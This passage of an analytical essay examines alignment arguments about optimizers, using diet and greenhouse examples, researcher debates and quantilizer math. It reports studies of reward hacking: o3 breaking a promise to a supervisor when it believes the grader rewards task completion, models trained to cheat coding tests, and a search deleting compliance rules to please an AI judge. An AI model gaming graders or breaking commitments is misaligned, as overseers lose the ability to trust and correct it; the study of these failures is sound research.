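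Yudkowsky's ranking makes more sense as a classification of designers' mistakes, since a designer who expects a terrible extreme will usually not build the system. But it could mislead readers into thinking that a complete list of options would cure edge instantiation. The designer could use the list to spot the problem in advance, but the best-scoring option would still be at the extreme.

### Three cases in a greenhouse

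Suppose a computer controls the heating in a greenhouse full of tomatoes. It can hold the greenhouse at any temperature from 16 °C, its temperature without heating, to 32 °C. At temperature T, each plant yields 5 − (T − 24)²/16 kilograms of fruit, so the yield is 5 kilograms at 24 °C and 1 kilogram at either end of the range.

**An extreme that the designer expected.** The grower tells the computer to spend as little as possible on heating. Each degree above 16 °C costs $4 a night, so the computer never turns the heating on and the plants yield 1 kilogram each. This is as far from the heating system's intended use as the controls allow, but the grower knew the prices and predicted it. Predicting the result does not change which temperature is cheapest, so the grower needs a different objective.

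**A surprising optimum in the interior.** The grower now tells the computer to maximize the weight of fruit. The grower has considered only 18, 19 and 20 °C, and expects the computer to choose 20 °C, for 4 kilograms per plant. The computer searches the whole range and chooses 24 °C, for 5 kilograms of watery tomatoes that customers refuse to buy. The objective omits flavor, but 24 °C is an ordinary greenhouse temperature exactly in the middle of the range, so a designer who looked for trouble only at the extremes would have missed the problem.

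**A ban that shifts the choice to its border.** The grower finds a juice factory that accepts watery tomatoes, and has by now measured the yield at every temperature. But a mold also thrives at around 24 °C, so the grower forbids all temperatures between 23.5 and 24.5 °C, but not those two values themselves. As the border argument in the previous section implies, the computer moves to one of them. Each plant then yields only about 16 grams less fruit. If the chance of mold is 30% at 24 °C and falls by 2 percentage points for each half degree, it is still 28%. The grower could have calculated all of this in advance, and 23.5 °C is as ordinary a temperature as 24 °C.

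The temperature at the border of the ban is nowhere near its highest or lowest possible value, though a critic might still call the border an edge because it is the boundary of what remains allowed. If every such border counted as an extreme, any patch that moved a system to its border would automatically confirm edge instantiation, and the claim would be much less informative.

The third case is also milder than the problem Arbital describes. The grower can solve it with one wider ban, because temperature is a single number and the whole range is easy to check. Arbital predicts a long series of failed patches only in a rich domain, but a single shift to the border of a ban can happen in a simple domain too.

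The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a similar example, although its author later commented that they no longer really agreed with the post. A cleaning robot rushes its work and breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and on the next run it breaks a blue one. Anyone who saw the first accident could have predicted the second, and breaking one vase is hardly extreme.

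### Stigler's cheapest diet

Economics has a real example of an expected extreme. In *The Cost of Subsistence*, Stigler (1945) looked for the cheapest diet that met nine requirements for calories, protein, minerals and vitamins, using the prices of 77 foods. His diet for 1939 cost $39.93 a year. According to *The Stigler diet* (Collins, 2012), it consisted of 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk.

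Dieticians' own low-cost diets were two or three times as expensive. Stigler's explanation, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, is that dieticians also consider the taste, variety and prestige of food. He left these out to separate the cost of nutrition from the cost of everything else people want from food. He wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". The diet was extreme and bad by most people's V, but the calculation was useful because nobody had to follow the diet.

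The same study also led to a harmless unforeseen maximum. Stigler knew of no method for finding the exact answer, so he used trial and error and did not claim that his diet was the cheapest. Two years later, the mathematician George Dantzig used Stigler's data to test the simplex method, his new procedure for solving linear problems. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalled that nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to find a diet that cost $39.69. Gass and Harris (2001), in *Stigler's diet problem*, list its ingredients, which include beef liver in place of the evaporated milk. Stigler had missed this cheaper diet, but it saved only 24 cents a year, or 0.6%.

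Diets like these contain so few foods because a linear problem has its best solution at a corner. Smith (1961), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, noted that a model with nine requirements needs at most nine foods. The number is often smaller. Bassi (1976), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, got a diet of seven foods from a model with 117 foods and 16 requirements.

But a corner solution doesn't have to look strange. *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior* (Wallingford and Masters, 2025) explains that early models often had only minimum requirements for a few nutrients, so they selected a few foods in extreme quantities. The paper's own teaching model has 21 minimums and 16 maximums for 22 nutrients, and a fixed number of calories. It selects familiar foods that students can imagine eating. The solution is still a corner, but it looks more normal because the model includes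 more of what matters to a person's health.

### Dantzig's diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He gave it data on more than 500 foods and a limit of under 1,500 calories a day. Because dieters are always hungry, he made the objective a feeling of fullness, which he scored as the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. A colleague objected that people solve such models to produce schedules for others to follow, not for themselves. Dantzig asked his wife Anne to cook whatever the computer chose, and over the next few days it produced these menus, along with more plausible dishes:

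| Item on the day's menu | What was wrong | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 500 gallons of vinegar | The data listed vinegar as containing no water | Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods |
| 200 bouillon cubes | The model had no limit on salt | At most three cubes a day |
| Two pounds of bran | Anne thought it would make him dangerously ill | At most a couple of cupfuls a day |
| Two pounds of blackstrap molasses | Another huge helping of a single food | None, because Anne put an end to the experiment |

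Dantzig published this story almost 40 years later and told it to amuse readers, so the quantities may not be exact. A 1,500-calorie diet could include 500 gallons of vinegar only if each gallon had at most 3 calories, but a gallon of real vinegar has several hundred. Either the data contained a second error or the story exaggerates the quantity.

All four menus seem to have surprised Dantzig, and each contained an extreme amount of something, so unforeseen maximums and edge instantiation both apply to every menu. He may well have expected the computer to produce something odd, but that is different from having considered 200 bouillon cubes as an option. The causes differed from one menu to the next.

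The vinegar came from a data error. Vinegar is mostly water, so with the correct figure it would have scored very low. The error mattered because the search covered more than 500 foods and found one whose score was mistakenly high. This is an example of Goodhart's curse. Someone planning meals by hand could have used the same data for years without noticing the error.

The bouillon was on the menu because the model had no limit on salt. Dantzig mentions no error in its data, and the cubes apparently did score well on dry weight per calorie. When he tested the plan by dissolving four cubes in a cup of hot water, he had to spit out the brine. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements didn't limit salt, and the doctor replied that most people have enough sense not to eat too much. The requirements relied on people's knowledge of food, which the model did not include. Edge instantiation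 explains why the menu had 200 cubes instead of five. Each additional cube raised the score by the same amount, so the number increased until it reached another limit.

Dantzig limited the number of bouillon cubes but not the amount of salt. If a ban always led to a similar option, the next menu should have contained another salty concentrate, but it contained bran. Bran replaced bouillon as the food the computer chose in bulk, but Dantzig doesn't describe the two as similar, nor does he describe bouillon as similar to vinegar. Perhaps his list had no other food with a comparable score and the same fault.

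Only the last substitution clearly fits the nearest unblocked strategy. Dantzig recalled that the menu was "almost exactly the same", with molasses in place of bran, and supposed that the two had similar nutritional contents. Bran and molasses are very different to a cook, but the computer had only a column of numbers for each food, and those numbers were apparently close. Dantzig would probably have missed molasses if he had tried to predict the substitute by thinking of other cereals, whereas comparing the numbers might have revealed it. To predict what a system will do after a patch, designers therefore need to measure similarity by the features the system uses, which may not be the ones they notice.

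*Conversable Economist* draws a single lesson from the story, that a computer solves the problem as stated and may give ridiculous results if people leave something out. That is true, but the menus needed different fixes. Someone had to correct the figure for vinegar, and a limit on salt would have dealt with the bouillon. Nobody in the story found a general way to say what was wrong with two pounds of bran or molasses. Anne solved that by writing her own diet, using some good ideas from the computer's menus, and Dantzig lost 22 pounds.

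### What a cap changes

Capping one food in a diet can leave the best possible score almost unchanged. Suppose three foods score 10, 9.8 and 4 points per 100 calories, and the diet is limited to 1,500 calories. The best diet consists entirely of the first food and scores 150. If the designer caps that food at 300 calories, it contributes 30 points and the second food fills the other 1,200 calories, for 117.6 points. The total is 147.6, only 1.6% lower, and the second food supplies about 80% of those points.

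The diet now has two foods because it has two limits. *Upper Bounded Variables in Linear Programming* (Dantzig and Johnson, 1957) describes this as the typical effect of upper bounds, since a favored activity can no longer meet the whole requirement. If the designer caps the second food at 300 calories too, the third must supply the remaining 900, and the score drops to 95.4.

These scores do not show whether the first cap did any good. Suppose the objection to the first food is that it contains 1 gram of salt per 100 calories. The score is 147.6 whether the second food is equally salty or has no salt, but the cap leaves the diet's salt at 15 grams in the first case and reduces it from 15 grams to 3 in the second.

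If the first two foods are equally salty and the third has no salt, capping each of the first two at 300 calories leaves 6 grams of salt. A direct limit of 6 grams of salt does slightly better, because it allows 600 calories of the first food and 900 of the third, which scores 96. It would also cover any other salty food on the list, including ones the designer never thought of.

Smith's study contains an even closer near-tie than this example. He looked for the lowest-calorie diet that met eight nutritional requirements. The best one contained haddock, lettuce, turnip tops and wheat germ, and came to 349.06 calories a day. The second-best contained cabbage instead of wheat germ and came to 349.28 calories. Banning wheat germ would therefore have added at most 0.22 calories, or about 0.06%.

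Whether these two diets are similar depends on what we compare. Cabbage is not much like wheat germ, but the other three foods are the same in both diets. The amounts also changed, with lettuce rising from about 40 leaves to 66. A developer would see a new strategy if they checked only the replaced ingredient, but a small variation if they compared the whole diets.

Price increases provide some further evidence because they act like mild penalties. Evaporated milk and navy beans became more expensive between 1939 and 1944, and Stigler's later diet replaced them with pancake flour and pork liver, which are not obvious equivalents. But Bassi found that all five foods from the 1939 diet, or very close substitutes such as dried milk for evaporated milk, appeared in the cheapest diets for 1975. Wallingford and Masters explain that the same nutritional limits often remain decisive when prices change,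 so most substitution is between foods with very similar nutrient densities.

If a food was in the diet because it supplied calcium cheaply, its replacement probably has to supply calcium too, which may be a reason to expect the two foods to be similar.

### The claims side by side

| | Unforeseen maximum | Edge instantiation | Nearest unblocked strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The best-scoring reachable option is missing from the designer's list | The score keeps rising toward some limit | A patch leaves high-scoring options close to the one it excludes, and the system can find them |
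| What it predicts | The system chooses something the designer did not list | Some quantity ends up at or near its limit, and the result looks unlike the intended case | The next choice resembles the excluded one and lies just outside the patch |
| What would count against it | Designers write their lists in advance, and the systems' choices are nearly always on them | Choices stay ordinary as the search gets stronger, and moving a limit does not move them | The next choice is no more similar to the excluded one than other high-scoring options are |
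| Would better foresight alone remove it? | Yes, if the list became complete enough to include the best option | No, the best option stays where it is | Only if the designer could describe the whole bad region and exclude it at once |

In all three cases, a designer who foresees the harm can prevent it by not running the system, but that does not remove the mechanism that would cause it.

### One argument from three claims

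The claims combine because each one counters a natural reply to the one before. A designer first argues that the system is safe because the best option on the list is good. The counterargument, from unforeseen maximums, is that the system may find a higher-scoring option that is not on the list.

The designer can reply that an unlisted option is no more likely to be harmful than any other. On that assumption, the risk of a harmful surprise was 9.8% in the earlier example, where 100 of the 1,000 options were harmful and the designer had listed 20 at random. But if high scores tend to come from sacrificing omitted variables, as edge instantiation claims, harmful options will be more common near the top of the ranking than elsewhere. If the best option had a 60% chance of being harmful, whether or not it was listed, the risk would be about 59%.

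The remaining reply is that the designer can exclude bad options as they appear. How well this works depends on how often a patch leads to another bad option. Suppose the first choice is harmful, and after each patch the next choice is harmful with probability r, regardless of what came before. The designer will then need 1/(1 − r) patches on average. That is about 1.1 patches if r is 10%, but 10 patches if r is 90% because each new option usually shares the fault of the one it replaces. When the system gains new abilities, it can reach options that the designer's list doesn't cover.

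Even then, the combined argument is not enough to predict a disaster, which also requires at least one bad choice to go unnoticed until it is too late to undo. If the designer can inspect every plan before the system carries it out, as Dantzig did, needing ten patches is only a nuisance. Dantzig went through four absurd menus, and the worst result was a mouthful of brine.

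## Whether the arguments apply to systems without a written objective

Dantzig's computer ranked diets by a formula he had written, but a language model contains no such formula. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a large collection of text. They then adjust it with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts. The scores shape the model, but the finished model does not necessarily compare options or pursue a score.

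Yudkowsky stated all three claims for systems that search for a high-scoring option, so critics have asked whether they apply to anything people will build. A system without a written objective can still end up with one, either because training produces a model that tries to score well or because someone builds a search around a model that does not.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In the comments on Arbital's page about nearest unblocked strategies, Paul Christiano accepted the reasoning but read it as a reductio only against building an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. In his view, a design that needs endless patches would be unworkable for many other reasons too, so he expected reasonable people to work on something else. He argued that people who want something they cannot define explicitly have to build a system that does not maximize anything explicitly defined. He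 also suggested, as a charitable reading, that AI researchers who dismiss such problems may doubt that sophisticated systems will be agents with explicit goals.

Christiano was not sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky suggested that they might disagree about whether the relevant advanced agents will be consequentialists or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would, and he expected Christiano to say no and cite approval-directed agents. Christiano had proposed these agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest. Yudkowsky bet that they would also turn out to maximize something once someone worked out their architecture. He promised to add a note that the problem depends on this kind of search, and the page now lists the preconditions described earlier.

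Choosing the highest-rated action is already a kind of maximizing, so the number of available actions matters. If each action is one keystroke on a keyboard with 100 keys, the overseer can consider all of them. But if each action is a 1,500-character message, there are 10^3000 possible messages, too many to consider, and some of them might persuade the overseer to give a high rating for bad reasons.

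If Christiano's objection is right, the three claims could still be true, but they would describe machines that sensible people don't build. The nearest unblocked strategy would lose its practical interest first, because it requires someone to keep patching a flawed goal. But his objection relies on a prediction about what builders will do, and developers of coding agents who forbid one cheat after another are some evidence against that prediction.

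### Goals without maximizing

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives a reason to think that useful systems could fall outside all three claims. She points out that exact maximization takes too much computation, so every real system with a goal only approximates it. She describes a spectrum of thermostats. A simple one switches the heating on and off, a better one also controls the windows, and one at the far end upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 °F.

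Grace imagines a simple robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without comparing ways to do so. None of the three arguments would apply to it. The robot does not search, so it will not find a high-scoring plan that its designer missed or push any quantity toward a limit. If the designer deletes a reflex, the robot may get stuck in the hallway, but it will not look for another route. It could still do something unexpected, like throwing away a dropped ring, but high-scoring accidents would be no more likely than others.

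Grace agrees that people will pay for systems that work out their own strategies, but argues that buyers also have a reason to limit this. If maximizers tend to cause harm when their goals are slightly wrong, buyers will prefer systems that stop short of maximizing. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace still expects the market to produce more agency than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

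This argument is weaker against unforeseen maximums than against edge instantiation. A system in the middle of the spectrum might never build a mining empire, but even a short search can find a solution its designer didn't foresee.

### Ordinary faces

Grace also questioned the claim that value is fragile. Yudkowsky had supported it with examples of objectives that leave one thing out. If the objective omits boredom, for example, the best future might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replied that such examples show what happens when a component of value is missing entirely, and imply little about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She showed eight generated faces that she had not cherry-picked. All looked ordinary, though she had once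 seen a generated face made of neon green goo.

A person who writes down human values from memory may forget to include boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. Grace argues that training on plenty of data produces much smaller errors. Her argument addresses the omitted variables behind edge instantiation. If a learned objective includes everything people care about, with roughly the right weights, a system has less to gain by sacrificing any of it.

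Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the most face-like image possible, according to such a program, would not look human. The dispute was partly about what "most face-like" means. The program behind Grace's examples trains two neural networks against each other: a generator that turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator that tries to tell those images from photographs. One critic of Soares noted that giving the generator its most probable input, with every random number set to zero, produces a normal face. His defenders answered that the relevant test is to search for the image the discriminator rates highest, which they expected to be horrifying.

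These positions are compatible because sampling and maximizing are different operations. A sampler produces each kind of image about as often as it occurs in the training data, however highly some strange image might score. But a typical essay isn't enough for someone who wants an excellent one, and the single most probable essay would be even less useful, since according to one participant a language model's most probable essay is just one word.

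Many image generators mix the two operations. They sample image x with a probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(βs(x))

where p(x) is the image's probability without guidance, s(x) is a rating, and β sets how much the rating counts. Suppose strange images have a combined probability of one in a million but rate 1 point higher than ordinary ones. At β = 0, the generator produces a strange image one time in a million. At β = 10 it does so about 2% of the time, and at β = 14 about 55% of the time. A user who raised β gradually would see almost nothing wrong for a long while.

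Grace's defenders said that people do not turn the setting up that far unless they want horrifying pictures. Her critics replied that faces are an easy case because the training data are full of them. Achieving something no human has achieved may require plans unlike any in the data, so a system that stays close to typical plans loses some of its value. People also recognize faces almost perfectly but can mistake a terrible plan for a good one, and a model trained on their judgments may reproduce the mistake.

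Edge instantiation would not apply to a system that only samples its outputs, and the nearest unblocked strategy usually wouldn't either. If a filter removes an output that had a 1% probability, each remaining output becomes about 1% more likely, so the replacement is probably an ordinary output rather than the one most similar to what was removed. But the sampled faces do not show that a learned score is safe to maximize. The guarantee in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires the score's error to be small for every reachable option, and the faces test only typical options.

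### Searching for what an evaluator likes

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued that developers should not build systems that search for whatever an evaluator rates highest. In the designs he criticizes, an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If the grader rates plans by how many diamonds it predicts they will produce, an actor that works exactly as intended searches for plans with high ratings. A plan that makes the grader overestimate the number of diamonds meets that goal as well as one that produces them.

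Turner compares two ways a mother might change a child who is goofing off at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, which would give him a reason to deceive her. Or she could make him care about working hard. In that case he still makes plans and judges them, but he gains nothing by misjudging how hard he is working. He moves away from friends who are talking about video games because he wants to concentrate in class.

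Turner does not object to reinforcement learning itself. He argues that reward during training changes how a system thinks, and that the resulting system may not care about reward. He also does not object to choosing between plans. A person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best is not searching all possible plans for the one that would produce the strongest feeling.

The chance of being fooled depends heavily on how many plans are searched. Suppose one plan in 1,000 fools the grader, and such plans always get the top rating. Someone who picks the highest-rated of 20 random plans is fooled about 2% of the time. This rises to about 63% with 1,000 plans and over 99.9% with 10,000.

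For designs with an actor and a grader, Turner reaches much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky. He also rejects patches such as adding more graders, since the actor would search for plans that fool them all. His alternative, a system that values the right things directly, would mainly undermine the edge instantiation argument, because the system would not search for the plan it most overrates.

Turner asks how anyone could build a grader that nobody can fool. Critics replied that the alternative, instilling values directly, has a similar problem because developers must get those values right. An idea that is clever by the system's values could look like a disastrous trick to its programmers. Another reader pointed out that a grader cannot be fooled if it gives 1 to a single fully specified plan and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed, and limited his claim to plans that people could not have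 specified themselves. He also conceded that someone else could fool the second child.

### Understanding and caring

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacks this whole family of scenarios on the grounds that a machine intelligent enough to take over the world should be able to work out what its programmers meant. One of its targets is a MIRI text in which a superintelligence told to maximize happiness might rewire people to be happiest sitting in jars. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent when it reaches the same conclusion.

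Loosemore considered a machine with extra code that compares its goal with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first.

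Yudkowsky and Loosemore seem to have had different designs in mind. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers' satisfaction is part of the score, so anything that raises it counts as success. Loosemore makes consultation a condition of every action, including brain surgery. His version blocks this particular plan, as long as the condition covers everything the machine does and the machine cannot get approval by deceiving people.

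More broadly, Loosemore objected that the scenarios assume a machine that treats its own conclusions as infallible. He argued that a real one would know that its concepts are vague and its reasoning can fail, and that it should take its programmers' protests as evidence of an error. He later clarified that he found it implausible that the same reasoning could be absurd about happiness and brilliant about everything else. He was not saying that a machine too stupid to understand people would be too stupid to be dangerous.

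Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, replied that such a machine might know what people meant and not care, as in the earlier case of the molecular smiles. It would learn nothing new from the protests, and the jars would still score higher under its objective. Bensinger added that programmers have to write the goal while the system is still weak, before there is a superintelligence they can ask how to write it. They could tell the system to adopt better values once it is intelligent enough, but they would first have to define "better" in code.

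If Loosemore were right, a system might still find options its designers had not listed, but it would discard the ones they would reject. Edge instantiation would be mostly harmless for the same reason. The nearest unblocked strategy argument would also fail, because a system told not to give people heroin would understand why and would not give them cocaine either.

### What language models change

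Language models weaken Bensinger's argument about timing. A model now understands ordinary language before developers finish shaping its behavior. They can write principles in plain English, have a model judge answers by those principles, and train on its judgments. They don't have to define "harmful" in code first, though training still has to make the model act on what it understands.

People disagree about how far this has succeeded. Some argue that language models already do what their users intend, and that alignment is therefore easier than MIRI expected. Others reply that MIRI never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, only that it would care about them. That reply is incomplete, because following instructions as intended is at least some evidence of what they call caring. But a model might also follow instructions because graders reward it, and in ordinary use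 its behavior would look the same either way.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* defends a position close to Christiano's. It proposes building systems that follow instructions safely instead of pursuing long-term outcomes of their own. The most important motivations are then the ones that make a system reject harmful options, and small flaws in its other values matter less. On this view, the three arguments matter most when a task gives the system strong reasons to find a harmful option it wouldn't reject.

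### Reinforcement learning and the grader

The most direct recent test of whether training makes a model pursue its score comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish a model that does what people want from one that does what it thinks the grader rewards.

The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. One copy of the model got documents stating that the grader preferred one Python style, such as single quotation marks, and that users preferred the opposite. A second copy got documents with these preferences swapped. Neither style is better, so a difference between the copies' code shows whose preference has more influence. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately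 trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users often favored the grader.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main tests, and smaller and partly uncertain on the other two.

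Another test had more at stake than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
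| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it received any documents, so most of the change came from learning that honesty would be rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

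These results supply one premise of the three claims, that expected score influences what the system does, even though nobody wrote the score into the model. They also qualify Turner's point that reward in reinforcement learning need not produce a system that pursues reward, since in this run it increasingly did. The results do not show a wide search, because each test measured a choice between two alternatives. They also do not show edge instantiation, which needs a score that keeps rising toward some limit.

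A comparison in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports the same conclusion. The paper gave identical tasks to two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share a base model but differ in later training. R1-Zero, whose later training consisted entirely of reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more often than V3. However, DeepSeek also trained V3 on examples of good answers, which may account for part of the difference.

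### More reasoning at answer time

Models can also spend more computation on each answer by reasoning in words first. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested how this affects cooperation. In its public goods game, four players each decide whether to put their points into a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back. If all four contribute, each ends with 200 points, but any one of them would do better by keeping the 100.

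OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, but in 33% of trials when the researchers made it work through 15 reasoning steps before choosing. OpenAI's o1, which reasons by default, contributed in 20 of 100. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in 100 trials and its reasoning version in 2, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 without reasoning and 93 with it. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players.

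More reasoning made most of these models act more as if they were maximizing their own payoff, but it may not have made them better at pursuing a goal they already had. In one trial, GPT-4o broke the decision into steps that ended with ensuring its self-interest, so the reasoning may have introduced that goal. Claude's results also suggest that the effect depends on how developers train a model.

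In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite. They asked whether a model's errors are consistent, as we would expect from a system pursuing the wrong goal, or vary between attempts. Their measure divides error into squared bias and variance, like the bakery's score in the section on edge instantiation. A bakery that always makes 190 loaves instead of 200 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. One that makes 190 half the time and 210 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

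The researchers sampled at least 30 answers per question in most tests, which covered science and general knowledge, software tasks, and AI safety questions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. When models reasoned for longer, more of their error came from variance, both across different questions and across answers to the same question. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore partly reflect a model's difficulty with a question rather than how hard it is optimizing.

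If most failures were inconsistent, edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy would be little help in predicting them, because random errors do not tend toward extremes or toward substitutes for a banned plan. Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model before reinforcement learning moves from one state to the next without optimizing anything, and that only a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that move between states are optimizers. Their theoretical argument has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts, since training does not pick a system at random.

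Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose a model's squared bias is 4 and its variance is 12, so 75% of its error comes from variance. After averaging 12 answers, the variance is 1, which is 20% of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini, but noted that a system acting in the world often cannot repeat its actions and average the results.

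Their main tests had correct answers, so there was little room for the objective U to differ from the intended value V. They expect that if developers specify the training objective badly, the resulting bias will dominate as models become more capable, and the three claims are about such badly specified objectives.

### Search built around a model

A system can maximize a score even if no model in it does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its agreement with a language model acting as judge. The agent was correctly flagging missing tax clauses, but the test data mislabeled this as a false alarm. The program then deleted the tax-compliance rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

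In a separate incident, an error in reading the judge's output gave a high score to instructions that had lost most of their content, and the program chose them over every correctly scored alternative. Both cases resemble Dantzig's vinegar, in which a search exploited one wrong number. They support Yudkowsky's expectation that something in a system will take a maximum, and they fit the unforeseen maximum argument better than the other two. A limit on how much the program could delete would not have corrected the label.

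## Which safeguards remove which premise

Most proposed safeguards, like a limit on how much a program may delete, remove only some premises of the three arguments. On Arbital's page about edge instantiation, Yudkowsky named three possible solutions: systems that optimize less hard, systems that avoid large side effects, and objectives that cover everything people value. Other Arbital pages suggest lists of approved actions. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested teaching a system the general rule behind its patches.

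### Choosing from the top fraction

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed replacing maximizers with quantilizers. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The system ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of them at random. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what a person might do. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

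The safety guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Rescaling the kept actions so that their probabilities add up to 1 divides each by q, and the discarded actions get zero. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

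Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If a person would cause a catastrophe once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000 times. The designer doesn't have to specify which actions are harmful, so the bound also covers harmful actions that nobody foresaw. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

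An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what q does. A model has three possible outputs. Two are ordinary, with a probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of 0.4, but a flaw in the score ranks it first, ahead of the 0.9 output. A quantilizer would do as follows:

| q | How often it picks the flawed output | Average true quality |
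|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

Choosing a good q requires estimating the harm hidden in the trusted distribution. The forum post *when to use quantilization* treats V as U plus a part the designer left out, and assumes that the trusted distribution loses at most k on average through the missing part. A quantilizer's expected V is then at least its expected U minus k/q. Suppose U runs evenly from 0 to 1 across the trusted distribution and k is 0.005. The top fraction q has an average U of 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q. This reaches its maximum of 0.9 at q = 0.1. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees only 0.495, as does q = 0.01. At q = 0.001 the guarantee falls to about −4.

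A quantilizer weakens all three mechanisms when the bad option is one that people rarely choose. If a patch removes such an option, the close neighbors that remain are probably rare too. A quantilizer does much less about bad options that people choose often. For example, many drivers might take the street past the school every morning.

### Where the bound breaks

Sometimes good options are as rare as bad ones. If people would find a solution one time in a billion, q has to be around one in a billion for the system to find it reliably. Multiplying a one-in-a-million risk by a billion gives a number far above 1, so the bound doesn't limit the risk.

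Repetition also weakens quantilization. A system that makes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 10^10 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. A harmful sequence that a person would produce once in a trillion attempts could then occur 1% of the time. This increased risk applies to harms that depend on a combination of decisions. If each decision causes harm separately, the expected total stays within ten times the person's. Quantilizing whole plans instead of single decisions restores the factor-of-ten limit, but the system then has to rank whole plans.

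MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Suppose a typical action does 100 units of harm and 101 units of good. The bound allows a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to do 1,000 units of harm and no good. The forum post similarly concludes that only imitation has a guarantee if the missing part of V can be arbitrarily good or bad, and that plain maximizing may be better if possible losses have a known limit.

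A satisficer might meet its threshold by building a maximizer. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid this if building a maximizer has very low probability under its trusted distribution. Whether it does depends on whose actions the distribution describes, since programmers often write optimizing software.

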